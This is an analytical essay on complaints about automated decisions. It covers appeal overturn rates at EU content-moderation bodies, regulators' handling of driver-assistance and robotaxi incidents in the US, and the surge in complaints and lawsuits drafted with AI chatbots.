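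Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives the centre's latest overturn rate as 74%, for the year to September 2026. The number of disputes also rose, to 43,000. The higher overturn rate may reflect the centre's decision to accept disputes about fraud from December 2025, or platforms may have become worse at moderation. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which a platform had left up a reported scam. If such cases made up half of all reviews and the overturn rate for the rest stayed at 59%, the overall rate would be about 73% without any change in how well platforms handled either kind of case.

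Experienced complainants also affect the average. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the hate speech cases that the centre reviewed in the year to March 2026, and won 68% of them. The Slovak group digiQ won 84%. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, filed hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, and won all 20 that the centre had reviewed by the time of its report. These groups look for clear violations, so their success rate is weak evidence about the posts that platforms leave up in general. Their cases still help to identify particular faults. Most of digiQ's cases concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed.

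Winning an appeal doesn't always change the outcome, because the platform may ignore the decision. A photographer in Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026 after losing. But when the centre ruled that TikTok should have taken down a news clip about the war in Ukraine with an AI-generated voice, the video was still online weeks later.

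Eder and colleagues report how often platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. An overturn rate that counts only rulings would not show most of that difference.

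### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

A random audit could tell the two imaginary insurers apart. An independent reviewer would draw 1,000 files from each insurer's 92,000 unappealed denials and decide each case again. The first insurer has 16,000 wrong denials in that group and the second has 1,000, so the samples would contain about 174 wrong denials for the first insurer and 11 for the second.

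The audit would work even if its reviewers were no more accurate than the people who hear appeals. They would call about 239 of the first insurer's 1,000 denials wrong and 109 of the second's. Many of these would be false alarms, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Anyone who knows the reviewers' accuracy can also correct for their mistakes. For the first insurer, (0.239 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 gives 0.174, the true share of wrong denials.

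Reviewers' accuracy is hard to measure because experts can disagree about whether a patient needs a treatment or whether a joke is hateful. Giving some files to several reviewers who don't know the original decision would at least show how often the reviewers disagree. An auditor would also have to ask for missing documents, or the audit would confirm denials of requests that would have been approved had they been complete.

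Platforms already publish something close to an audit. The Digital Services Act requires very large ones to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and most report it with three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right.
- Precision is the share of removed content that really broke the rules.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught.

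Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, according to Trujillo and colleagues. These figures are compatible because most posts are harmless. If 100 posts in a million break the rules and the system removes 52 of them along with two innocent ones, it classifies 99.995% of all posts correctly but misses nearly half of those that break the rules. Precision matters most to people whose posts are removed, while recall matters most to people who are being abused.

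An outside audit would make these numbers easier to trust. The platforms evaluate their own systems and seem to measure different things. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for adverts. The law also requires separate results for each of the 24 official EU languages, which could show whether software makes more mistakes in Slovak than in English. Only Facebook and Instagram provided results for all of them.

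An audit should also cover favourable decisions and record whether software or a person made each decision. This would allow the first fair comparison between decisions made by software and those made by people.

An auditor reviewing platforms' decisions would first need to see the content. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 items between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two. Random sampling would fail for the same reason unless a regulator could require platforms to keep the content they remove and hand it over.

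## Complaints and comments about cars

When a car brakes for no reason or turns across someone's path, the manoeuvre is over before anyone can dispute it. It can't be undone, unlike the refusal the benefit office gave Nadia, which stays on file only until the office replaces it. People can only ask afterwards for money, a repair or a change in how the cars drive, and the company often holds the best evidence of what happened.

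The person harmed may also have no connection with the company. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and she ended up in the path of an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024) describes what followed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*. The taxi hit her 0.78 seconds after she entered its lane and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It then almost immediately began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could not have stepped in quickly enough. The woman had no contract with Cruise and no decision to appeal, though she was reportedly due to receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

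A human is still driving when a car uses driver assistance, such as automatic braking or lane keeping, and carmakers usually argue that this makes the driver fully responsible when the system fails. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024) thinks they are probably wrong under American law, which lets courts divide responsibility between driver and manufacturer. Robertson also encourages customers to bring fraud and warranty claims when a company exaggerates what its system can do, so that the company has a reason to fix the product before anyone is hurt.

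### From a complaint to a recall

American drivers can report a fault online, by telephone or by post to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA publishes the complaints, and its technical staff review each one. If a complaint suggests a safety problem, they consider how severe the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and how many cars it could affect.

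The agency may then open a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish within eight months. If the problem needs more study, the agency conducts an engineering analysis, with a target of 18 months. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* says that no set number of complaints triggers an investigation and staff do not contact everyone who complains.

An investigation can end in a recall, which the manufacturer can start voluntarily or NHTSA can order. The manufacturer must then fix the defect, usually by repairing or replacing the faulty part, or in rare cases buy back the car. A recall also helps owners who never complained, but someone whose complaint does not lead to a recall may hear nothing more.

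People can also petition the agency to investigate. A March 2023 petition called for a recall of every Tesla built since 2013 because features such as one-pedal driving might lead drivers to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA aims to finish reviewing a petition within four months. This review took three years and found no evidence of a defect, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026).

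### Searching 440,999 complaints

Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS*, searched the 440,999 complaints in NHTSA's database from 27 October 2015 to 1 May 2021. ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. They counted a complaint as relevant if it contained at least one phrase from a list, and found 1,141, or about one in 390. These were the most common groups of phrases:

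| Phrases in the complaint | Share of the 1,141 |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic or emergency braking | 23.8% |
| Adaptive cruise control and similar names | 16.6% |
| Lane keep assist | 16.6% |
| Automatic steering or steering assist | 12.8% |
| Autopilot or pilot assist | 12.4% |
| Forward collision or rear cross-traffic warnings | 7.9% |
| Blind-spot assist or warning | 1.5% |

The keyword search probably missed many relevant complaints. For example, a driver who wrote that the car "slammed on the brakes by itself" would have used none of the listed phrases. Ayoub and colleagues then trained a language model to recognise relevant complaints, but they used the keyword results as the correct answers, so the training data had the same omissions.

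The percentages don't show which feature fails most often, because they don't account for how many cars had each feature or how far people drove with it switched on. Tesla is not among the manufacturers named in the study, and the data end shortly before complaints about Tesla's braking began to rise.

Ayoub and colleagues reviewed 67 academic papers and found that researchers concentrated on human factors, such as drivers who misunderstand or overtrust a system, while complainants mostly described faults in the car. Both groups may be biased, since researchers often study drivers and drivers rarely report their own mistakes.

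Honda made a similar point when NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in its Insight and Passport cars. According to *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a summary of the investigation, the company knew of 412 possibly relevant reports but suggested that some customers had not understood the system properly. A misunderstanding can still indicate a real problem, because drivers need to know when their car might brake.

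### Teslas that braked for no reason

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 354 complaints it had received in nine months about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Drivers said that 2021 and 2022 models had braked suddenly at highway speeds while driver assistance was on, sometimes repeatedly on one trip. Owners called this "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars.

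By 4 May, the number of complaints had more than doubled to 758, according to a letter NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla asking for information. Some drivers may have been reporting earlier incidents after hearing about the investigation. The agency later noted that complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and several media reports. A worsening fault is a less obvious explanation, because Tesla had released software updates in February and March to reduce unexpected braking.

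NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, more than four years after it began, without requiring Tesla to act. By then it had 1,182 complaints and estimated the number of cars at 695,000. A typical complaint described the car losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a clear road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, because the cars stayed in their lanes and the agency had found no collisions. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

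New reports had become rare, falling from 45 incidents in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The software updates may have worked, but owners may also have grown used to the braking, stopped using the feature or lost interest in complaining once the publicity faded.

The absence of collisions applies only to the cars NHTSA investigated. Robertson describes an eight-car pile-up on San Francisco's Bay Bridge in November 2022 that injured nine people, including a two-year-old. The driver of the Tesla at the front blamed phantom braking, but the car was a Model S, which the investigation did not cover.

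Crashes seem to have mattered more to NHTSA than the number of complaints. In April 2024, it moved an investigation of unexpected braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 1,294 complaints, not many more than Tesla's eventual total, but also 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injuries. Engadget's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla's remote parking crashes* reports that the agency closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, because its 159 incidents were minor and happened at low speed.

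That is a sensible way to set priorities if the agency can't pursue everything, but it means hundreds of frightened drivers can describe the same fault accurately and still not get a recall.

### Drivers who switch the system off

Drivers can often turn off a feature they dislike, and no regulator will hear about it. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and weighted the results to represent the UK population. Its *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that 54% switched off at least one of five main assistance features at least some of the time. The figures were 46% for speed assist, 42% for lane keeping, 34% for emergency braking, 32% for attention monitoring and 30% for blind-spot monitoring.

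People sometimes switch off a feature without being dissatisfied with it. Most people who disabled speed assist said they didn't need it, but half of those who disabled lane keeping, or roughly a fifth of its users, found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

Which? also asked drivers to write in after it found a potentially dangerous fault in the lane-keeping system of the MG 4, which MG later fixed with a software update. It received hundreds of emails, and its article *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’* says the vast majority condemned the technology. One man's rented Cupra braked from 110 to 40 km/h on a motorway after apparently reading a sign on a side road. One owner's Kia braked on tight bends if someone was standing on the pavement ahead. Eileen, 75, said her Hyundai had reported a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone and suddenly turned the steering wheel as she passed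 parked cars.

The emails are good evidence that such incidents happen, but they don't reliably indicate what most drivers think. In the survey, 46% of drivers did not report switching off any of the five features. A few emails were favourable. A Toyota owner called lane assist "lovely", and a Volvo owner complained that the car's steering correction was too weak.

Volvo replied that feedback from thousands of owners made it confident that its system was well balanced. Hyundai said that drivers remained responsible for driving and could adjust the features or turn them off each time they started the car. Volkswagen said it could not respond meaningfully without details of the individual cars.

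A carmaker that reacted only to complaints could make its cars less safe. Koopman points out that designers have to balance false alarms against the need to react quickly to real obstacles. A driver notices every false alarm, but someone whose car brakes in time may not realise that it prevented a crash. If engineers made automatic braking less sensitive, complaints might fall while crashes increased. To find the right balance, engineers would need crash records and tests as well as complaints.

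### What people in San Francisco wrote

People outside a driverless car can't switch it off, but many have written about the cars to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that decides whether driverless taxis may carry paying passengers. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 comments (2,283 sentences) submitted about paid services in San Francisco between 6 February 2020 and 13 August 2023. Most of the commenters seemed to have encountered the cars while using the road themselves, and only a few reported having ridden in one.

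Nordhoff read the comments to identify themes, chose keywords for each theme, and had a program count the sentences containing at least two of them. These are some of the results:

| Theme | Different keywords | Sentences counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous encounters | 14 | 76 |
| No eye contact or gestures | 10 | 76 |
| Blocked roads and congestion | 19 | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 9 | 51 |
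| Privacy | 14 | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 10 | 26 |
| Better safety than with human drivers | 4 | 1 |
| Breaking traffic rules | 8 | 0 |
| Too little data from companies | 5 | 0 |

Nordhoff quotes eight favourable comments about the cars, although the keyword search found only one sentence about better safety. To count, a sentence had to contain two of that theme's four keywords, which were "approve", "support", "safer than" and "feel safer". "I support driverless cars" would not count because it contains only one. If the program looked for exact phrases, "I feel much safer" would not match "feel safer", because "much" separates the two words. The four keywords can form only six pairs, compared with 91 for the 14 keywords about dangerous encounters.

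The method could also put praise in the wrong category. One supporter of driverless cars complained that human drivers "ignore pedestrians in crosswalks". That comment contains "pedestrian" and "crosswalk", two keywords for the theme about missing eye contact, so under the stated rule it would count as a criticism of driverless cars.

The program also missed criticism. It counted no sentences as reports of a car breaking traffic rules, although Nordhoff quotes someone who saw a Cruise taxi run a stop sign. It left more than four-fifths of all sentences without a theme, so the table can't show how common each opinion was or how many of the 325 comments supported the cars. To count the supportive comments, a few people could read all 325 and label each one in favour, against or mixed.

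The comments are often specific. One person timed a driverless car that stopped behind a fire engine in the middle of an intersection and stayed there for 10 minutes before backing out. Another was on a bus blocked by a stationary car and gave up waiting after 20 minutes. Cyclists and pedestrians said they rely on eye contact to know whether a driver has seen them. A blind commenter worried about a collision while crossing a street with a guide dog. Others objected to companies testing on public streets without residents' consent or to the loss of taxi drivers' jobs, concerns that would remain even if the cars drove perfectly.

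Supporters also wrote from experience. Two cyclists who had been hit by cars said they felt safer around driverless ones. Another writer had been sceptical before trying a ride, had since taken about 50, and compared the cars to "big orange cows". Supporters and critics may both have described accurately what they saw, since a car that always stops for pedestrians can also stop in front of a bus.

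### What the regulator decided

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The decision followed several hours of public testimony, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The vote was 3 to 1, and San Francisco asked for the decision to be put on hold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Nordhoff's data end three days after the vote, so any comments from those last days could not have influenced it.

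CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved Waymo's application because the company had met the existing requirements and submitted a complete passenger safety plan. The approval was not based on whether residents wanted the cars.

A week later, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the number of cars the company could operate. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after learning that the company had not pointed out that its car dragged the injured woman. Koopman suggests that earlier complaints may have contributed to that injury. After months of criticism for blocking traffic, Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately after certain collisions, which would have addressed a common complaint but created a rarer and much worse danger.

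Comments on Waymo's latest expansion were far more favourable. In January 2026, the company asked the CPUC to approve an updated safety plan so that it could serve more of northern and southern California and use a new vehicle. The CPUC received 29 responses in support and two protests. Supporters included organisations of blind people, chambers of commerce, cycling groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee objected that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that local governments should have a say.

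CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected both protests and approved the plan on 14 August. Under the CPUC's rules, this kind of protest cannot object on policy grounds to something the commission has already authorised. Staff said that local control belonged in a separate rule-making process and that road safety was a matter for the DMV. A transit agency worried about blocked tracks therefore has to work out which regulator handles each part of the problem.

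The 2023 comments came largely from individuals, while nearly all the 2026 responses came from organisations, so the change from mostly critical comments to 29 supportive responses does not show that Californians have come to like driverless cars. Some of the organisations may have had contact with Waymo, which has encouraged supporters elsewhere to write to officials. The responses also did not decide the outcome, because staff only had to check whether the plan met the rules.

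### The freeway restriction

The DMV acted much faster when Waymo's cars drove into places where people were working. Some entered freeway construction zones in May 2026, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles the next month. In November, three more entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California's freeways from 11 November until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

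Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). A video of the car at the police traffic stop had spread online, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but the DMV based its decision mainly on the repeated entries into construction zones.

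The DMV took days to act, whereas NHTSA's Tesla investigation took years. The two regulators have different jobs. The DMV can restrict a permit when it sees an immediate hazard, while NHTSA was investigating a possible defect in cars that hundreds of thousands of people already owned. The danger in the DMV's case was also easier to demonstrate, because anyone could see that a car had driven into a closed lane with workers in it.

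### Giving a ticket to an empty car

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo on 27 September 2025 but could not ticket it, because state law required officers to present tickets for moving violations to a human driver (The Washington Times, 2025). They had to contact the company instead. Waymo's cars could still get parking tickets. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, but the company was also providing more rides, so its cars may not have become worse at parking.

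Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation. They can leave it with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed to put someone at risk. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline.

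The law creating notices of traffic violations for self-driving cars set no specific fine or other penalty, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. But KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* says that repeated or severe violations can lead to increasingly strong measures, including the loss of a permit. Losing a permit is a more serious threat to a company with a large fleet than the price of a ticket.

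Only a peace officer can issue a notice, so a pedestrian who jumps out of a car's way has to find an officer who saw it or complain some other way. The company is also responsible for reporting the notice to the DMV, which could check for missing notices by comparing the company's reports with police records.

### Fines from traffic cameras

Traffic camera software flags human drivers for suspected violations. These drivers are usually better equipped to make a case than someone who was nearly hit by a car, because there is a photograph, a recorded time and place, and an official procedure for objecting, as with Amsterdam's parking fines.

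The photograph's value as evidence depends on the alleged offence. It can show that the software misread a number plate. It may not show clearly whether an object in a driver's hand was a phone, and it will not show that a tree hid the speed limit sign a hundred metres earlier. A driver contesting a speeding fine may also need the camera's calibration record.

Even accurate software can wrongly flag many innocent people if the offence is rare. Suppose a camera checks a million drivers, of whom 10,000 are holding a phone. It catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so more than a third are wrong. If a human reviewer removes 95% of the false flags, about 250 innocent drivers still get a fine.

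Some wrongly fined drivers will pay anyway. If a £70 fine falls to £35 for prompt payment and objecting forfeits the discount, objecting saves money on average only for a driver with a better than even chance of winning, and it also takes time. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that camera fines are correct, as it is for insurers' denials.

### Who writes in

Drivers are much more likely to report a problem to the company than to the regulator. Tesla had 25,731 reports of unexpected braking, about 22 for each complaint to NHTSA, although some owners may have reported several incidents. Tesla's count became public only because of the investigation.

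Bystanders face more obstacles to complaining. A driver who brakes hard behind a Tesla can't tell whether software or a person slowed it down. In San Francisco, one commenter saw a driverless car hit a vehicle whose elderly driver spoke little English and had "no recourse to follow up". The incident appears in Nordhoff's data only because the commenter wrote about it.

Others call emergency services and never contact a transport regulator. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority cited a series of 911 calls when it asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plans. The calls described erratic driving and cars that blocked lanes for minutes to hours. The reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total, according to a California State Assembly paper.

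California's new rules should reduce the need to rely on people who write in. They require driverless-car companies to report system failures, hard braking, stuck cars and miles driven, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can use the mileage to calculate how often cars get stuck per million miles, which letters alone could not show. It will still need to hear from pedestrians, because a hard-braking record will not show whether the person in the crosswalk was frightened.

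## Complaints written with the help of AI

People who would once have given up on a complaint can now ask a chatbot to write it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, public bodies in several countries have reported getting more complaints, longer ones, or both. This makes complaint counts harder to interpret, because a rise may mean that decisions have got worse or only that complaining has got easier.

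Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define "agentic flooding" as a surge in requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. They use "agent" loosely, to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web. Their study covers complaints, benefit claims, lawsuits and comments on planning, and it does not separate challenges to automated decisions from challenges to human ones.

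### Minutes to write, hours to answer

Nadia, the housing benefit claimant, could show a chatbot her refusal letter and payslips, ask what the income rule means and have an objection ready in minutes. That saves her time and spares her some of the dread of dealing with the office, but someone there still has to read her letter, look up her wages and reply.

Suppose the office's staff can answer 1,000 complaints a month at half an hour each, and 900 arrive. If the number rises to 1,200, the backlog grows by 200 a month. After a year, 2,400 people are waiting, and a new complaint takes more than two months to reach the front of the queue, even if it was written without AI. Longer letters can also create a backlog. If 900 arrive but each takes 45 minutes, staff can answer 667, and the backlog grows by 233 a month. Schmitz and colleagues call the first kind of surge quantitative and the second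 qualitative.

Checking false claims about the law takes even more time. In *How AI Is changing customer complaints in automotive retail*, the law firm Freeths describes letters from car buyers that misquote the Consumer Rights Act, misread warranties or cite invented cases. Some customers now send a formal complaint before speaking to the dealership. Freeths sells dealers a helpline for such letters, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but courts report it too. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the law lecturer Damien Charlotin listed an estimated 712 court decisions about content invented by AI, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

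With AI, sending a complaint may soon take as little effort as writing one. The digital government specialist Tom Loosemore wrote in Computer Weekly that an AI-prepared appeal over a council tax band takes one click and costs about 12p. *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (Beckett, 2026) describes building an agent to email requests for documents to the European Commission, which often ignores such requests for months.

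### Eighty-four surges in 11 countries

Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax, courts and freedom of information. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that AI might be flooding. Further rounds of the model gathered evidence on nearly all of them and recommended which to keep, and Schmitz made the final choice. A case had to pass three tests:

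- There was a specific way in which AI could make the service cheaper to use.
- An official statement or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this.
- The public body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 countries passed the tests, and the third test excluded the most candidates. Officials cited AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, regulatory complaints for 10 and benefits for nine.

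Submissions had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and 42 cases showed both changes. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text and did everything else themselves. A few cases involved fraud or sabotage, such as AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit in Brazil, but most involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

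Only 25 of the 84 cases studied by Schmitz and colleagues have figures on volume. Of the 12 cases they plot, only some start to rise around the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and others were already rising. Demand for a public service also depends on new laws, the economy and how many people the service refuses. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how much of any rise AI caused, or how common flooding is.

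Reports from officials in many places suggest that AI is increasing demand for at least some services, since so many officials are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. However, they might share a mistake because they read the same news about chatbots, and because blaming a backlog on AI is less embarrassing than blaming it on too few staff or too many bad decisions. On the other hand, the study probably misses many real cases, because staff who may recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter can't do so in a form with ten short boxes.

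### Complaints about credit reports

The largest series comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator that passes people's complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus. These are the totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), with the growth worked out from them:

| Year | Complaints | Average yearly growth since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
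| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

How much of the growth in complaints seems due to AI depends on which earlier years are used to project the trend. If complaints had kept growing after 2021 at the pace they did from 2019 to 2021, the CFPB would have received 7.9 million in 2025, more than it did. If they had kept growing after 2023 at the slower pace of 2021 to 2023, it would have received about 2.8 million in 2025, leaving nearly 4 million that the earlier trend doesn't explain.

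Complaints about credit reports made up 88% of the 2025 total and had increased more than 37-fold since 2019, while all other complaints together had increased about fourfold. Easier drafting alone can't explain this difference, because a chatbot can write about a mortgage as easily as about a credit report. People in Georgia also filed about 22 times as many complaints per person as people in Vermont, although the same chatbots are available in both states.

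The annual report says that the increases coincide with language models and AI agents that help "bad actors" flood the system. In a later statement, the CFPB gave a longer list of causes: credit repair firms that file complaints for paying customers, influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools, and new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise people's scores. The longer list fits the figures better. AI probably makes a credit repair firm's work much cheaper, but the firm's business depends on people with bad credit records, who are more common in some states than in others.

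### Lawsuits without lawyers

The change is much clearer in American federal courts. The Decoder reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California analysed 4.5 million civil lawsuits. People without lawyers had filed about 11% of cases for two decades, but in the 2025 fiscal year they filed 16.8%. TechSpot reports that these figures exclude prisoners, and that court records from the first six months of cases filed without lawyers had grown by 158% from the average before AI.

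The researchers also tested a sample of 1,600 complaints for AI-generated text and flagged more than 18% of those from 2026. That may be too few to explain the whole rise. In an example with 1,000 lawsuits from an earlier year, 110 are filed without a lawyer. If the 890 filed by lawyers stay the same, a share of 16.8% means about 180 without a lawyer, or 70 more. If the sample is typical of people without lawyers, about 32 of the 180 contain AI-generated text. Even if none of those 32 people would have sued without AI, they account for less than half of the 70 additional lawsuits.

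The detector could have missed AI-written text that people had edited, and some people may have asked a chatbot how to sue but written the complaint themselves. So AI could still account for most of the rise. But another change in the same years, such as easier electronic filing or higher legal fees, might account for some of it.

British figures are harder to interpret. Benefit appeals rose by more than 60% after the first AI tools for benefit claimants appeared in 2022, according to Loosemore's article, but the number of appeals also depends on how many claims the government refuses. The Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with letting and estate agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, alongside greater awareness of rights and the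 new Renters' Rights Act. Chatbots were already popular in 2024, so this comparison can't show how complaints changed when chatbots first arrived.

### What the people who read them report

Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles complaints under the GDPR. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reported in June that the commissioners were asking people to "submit something short and to the point". In October, Rhondda Cynon Taf council in south Wales said in its annual report on social services complaints that people were probably using AI to write more of them, and that it had noticed the same in its other procedures (Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). In November, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* described British councils and caseworkers dealing with more and longer complaints with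 no extra budget.

These accounts are good evidence of what the work now feels like, but weaker evidence of how many complaints AI has produced, because staff mostly judge by style. Staff could easily mistake a retired solicitor's letter citing three statutes for AI writing. If they take AI-sounding letters less seriously, they may also dismiss the people who needed the help most, such as the Boston tenants who did not know the phrase "reasonable accommodation". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that advises businesses, warns them not to treat the use of AI as a sign that a claim lacks merit.

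### Whether AI-written complaints succeed

There is very little evidence on whether using AI improves people's chances. Schmitz and colleagues note that some German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, but found no evidence that claimants' chances had improved. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes Amr Abouelmagd, who used ChatGPT in a child custody dispute and won an order from a Supreme Court justice. He also had advice from friends and court clerks, and a single case can't show how often people who use AI succeed.

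The success rate of complaints could fall even if AI improves every letter, because AI also makes complaining quicker. Suppose a successful appeal is worth £200, and preparing one takes four hours that the claimant values at £12 each. Someone who cares only about the money will appeal if the chance of winning is above 24%, since 0.24 × £200 = £48. If a chatbot cuts the work to half an hour, that threshold drops to 3%. More people with weak cases will then appeal, and the average success rate will fall. Some of the new appeals will be strong ones, from people whom fear or poor English had kept away.

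More people can get relief even while the success rate falls. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reports that complaints to the CFPB from Alabama rose by 106% in a year, while the share that ended in some relief fell from 49% to 35% after the bureau's leadership changed. For every 100 complaints filed earlier, 206 were filed later, and the number that brought relief rose from 49 to about 72. The group blames the new leadership for the lower rate, and the figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

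Nationally, the three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Such relief usually means a change to someone's credit file. Given this increase, it seems unlikely that nearly all of the new complaints were spurious. But the bureaus used different definitions of relief, and they may have deleted some accurate debts because that was cheaper than defending them.

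Insurance appeals are a more promising use, since patients and doctors appealed only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. By 2025, services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health were using AI to draft appeals for American patients. If such tools doubled the number of appeals and the additional ones succeeded half as often, the overturn rate would drop from about 81% to 61%, but 50% more patients would win.

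### Making it harder to complain

Governments had responded to AI in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly in small ways such as publishing guidance. In 14 cases they made the service harder to use. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy. Schmitz and colleagues expect these quick restrictions to contain most floods of submissions. They also expect governments to overuse the restrictions, because the alternatives take years.

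A fee can deter people as much as the effort of complaining once did. In the £200 example, the chatbot saves the claimant effort worth £42, so a £42 fee would leave a person with a 20% chance of winning no better off than before. Refunding the fee to winners would protect people with strong cases, if they can afford to pay £42 upfront.

Since February 2026, the CFPB has required people to confirm that their complaint is truthful and to read notices telling them to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain. The regulator has also started to verify users' email addresses and mobile numbers. The credit bureaus had pressed for changes, saying that credit repair firms and bots were sending "meritless" and duplicate complaints, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

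The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, objected that people who want to complain about a mortgage or a debt collector also see the notices (NCLC (2026)). One expert quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* thought the changes would reduce complaints, and another worried about their effect on vulnerable people. Both may be right. Checking identities is a sensible way to stop firms from filing complaints in the names of people who never asked them to. The need for the notices is less clear, because in 88% of credit reporting complaints the person said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, although the companies' records give different rates.

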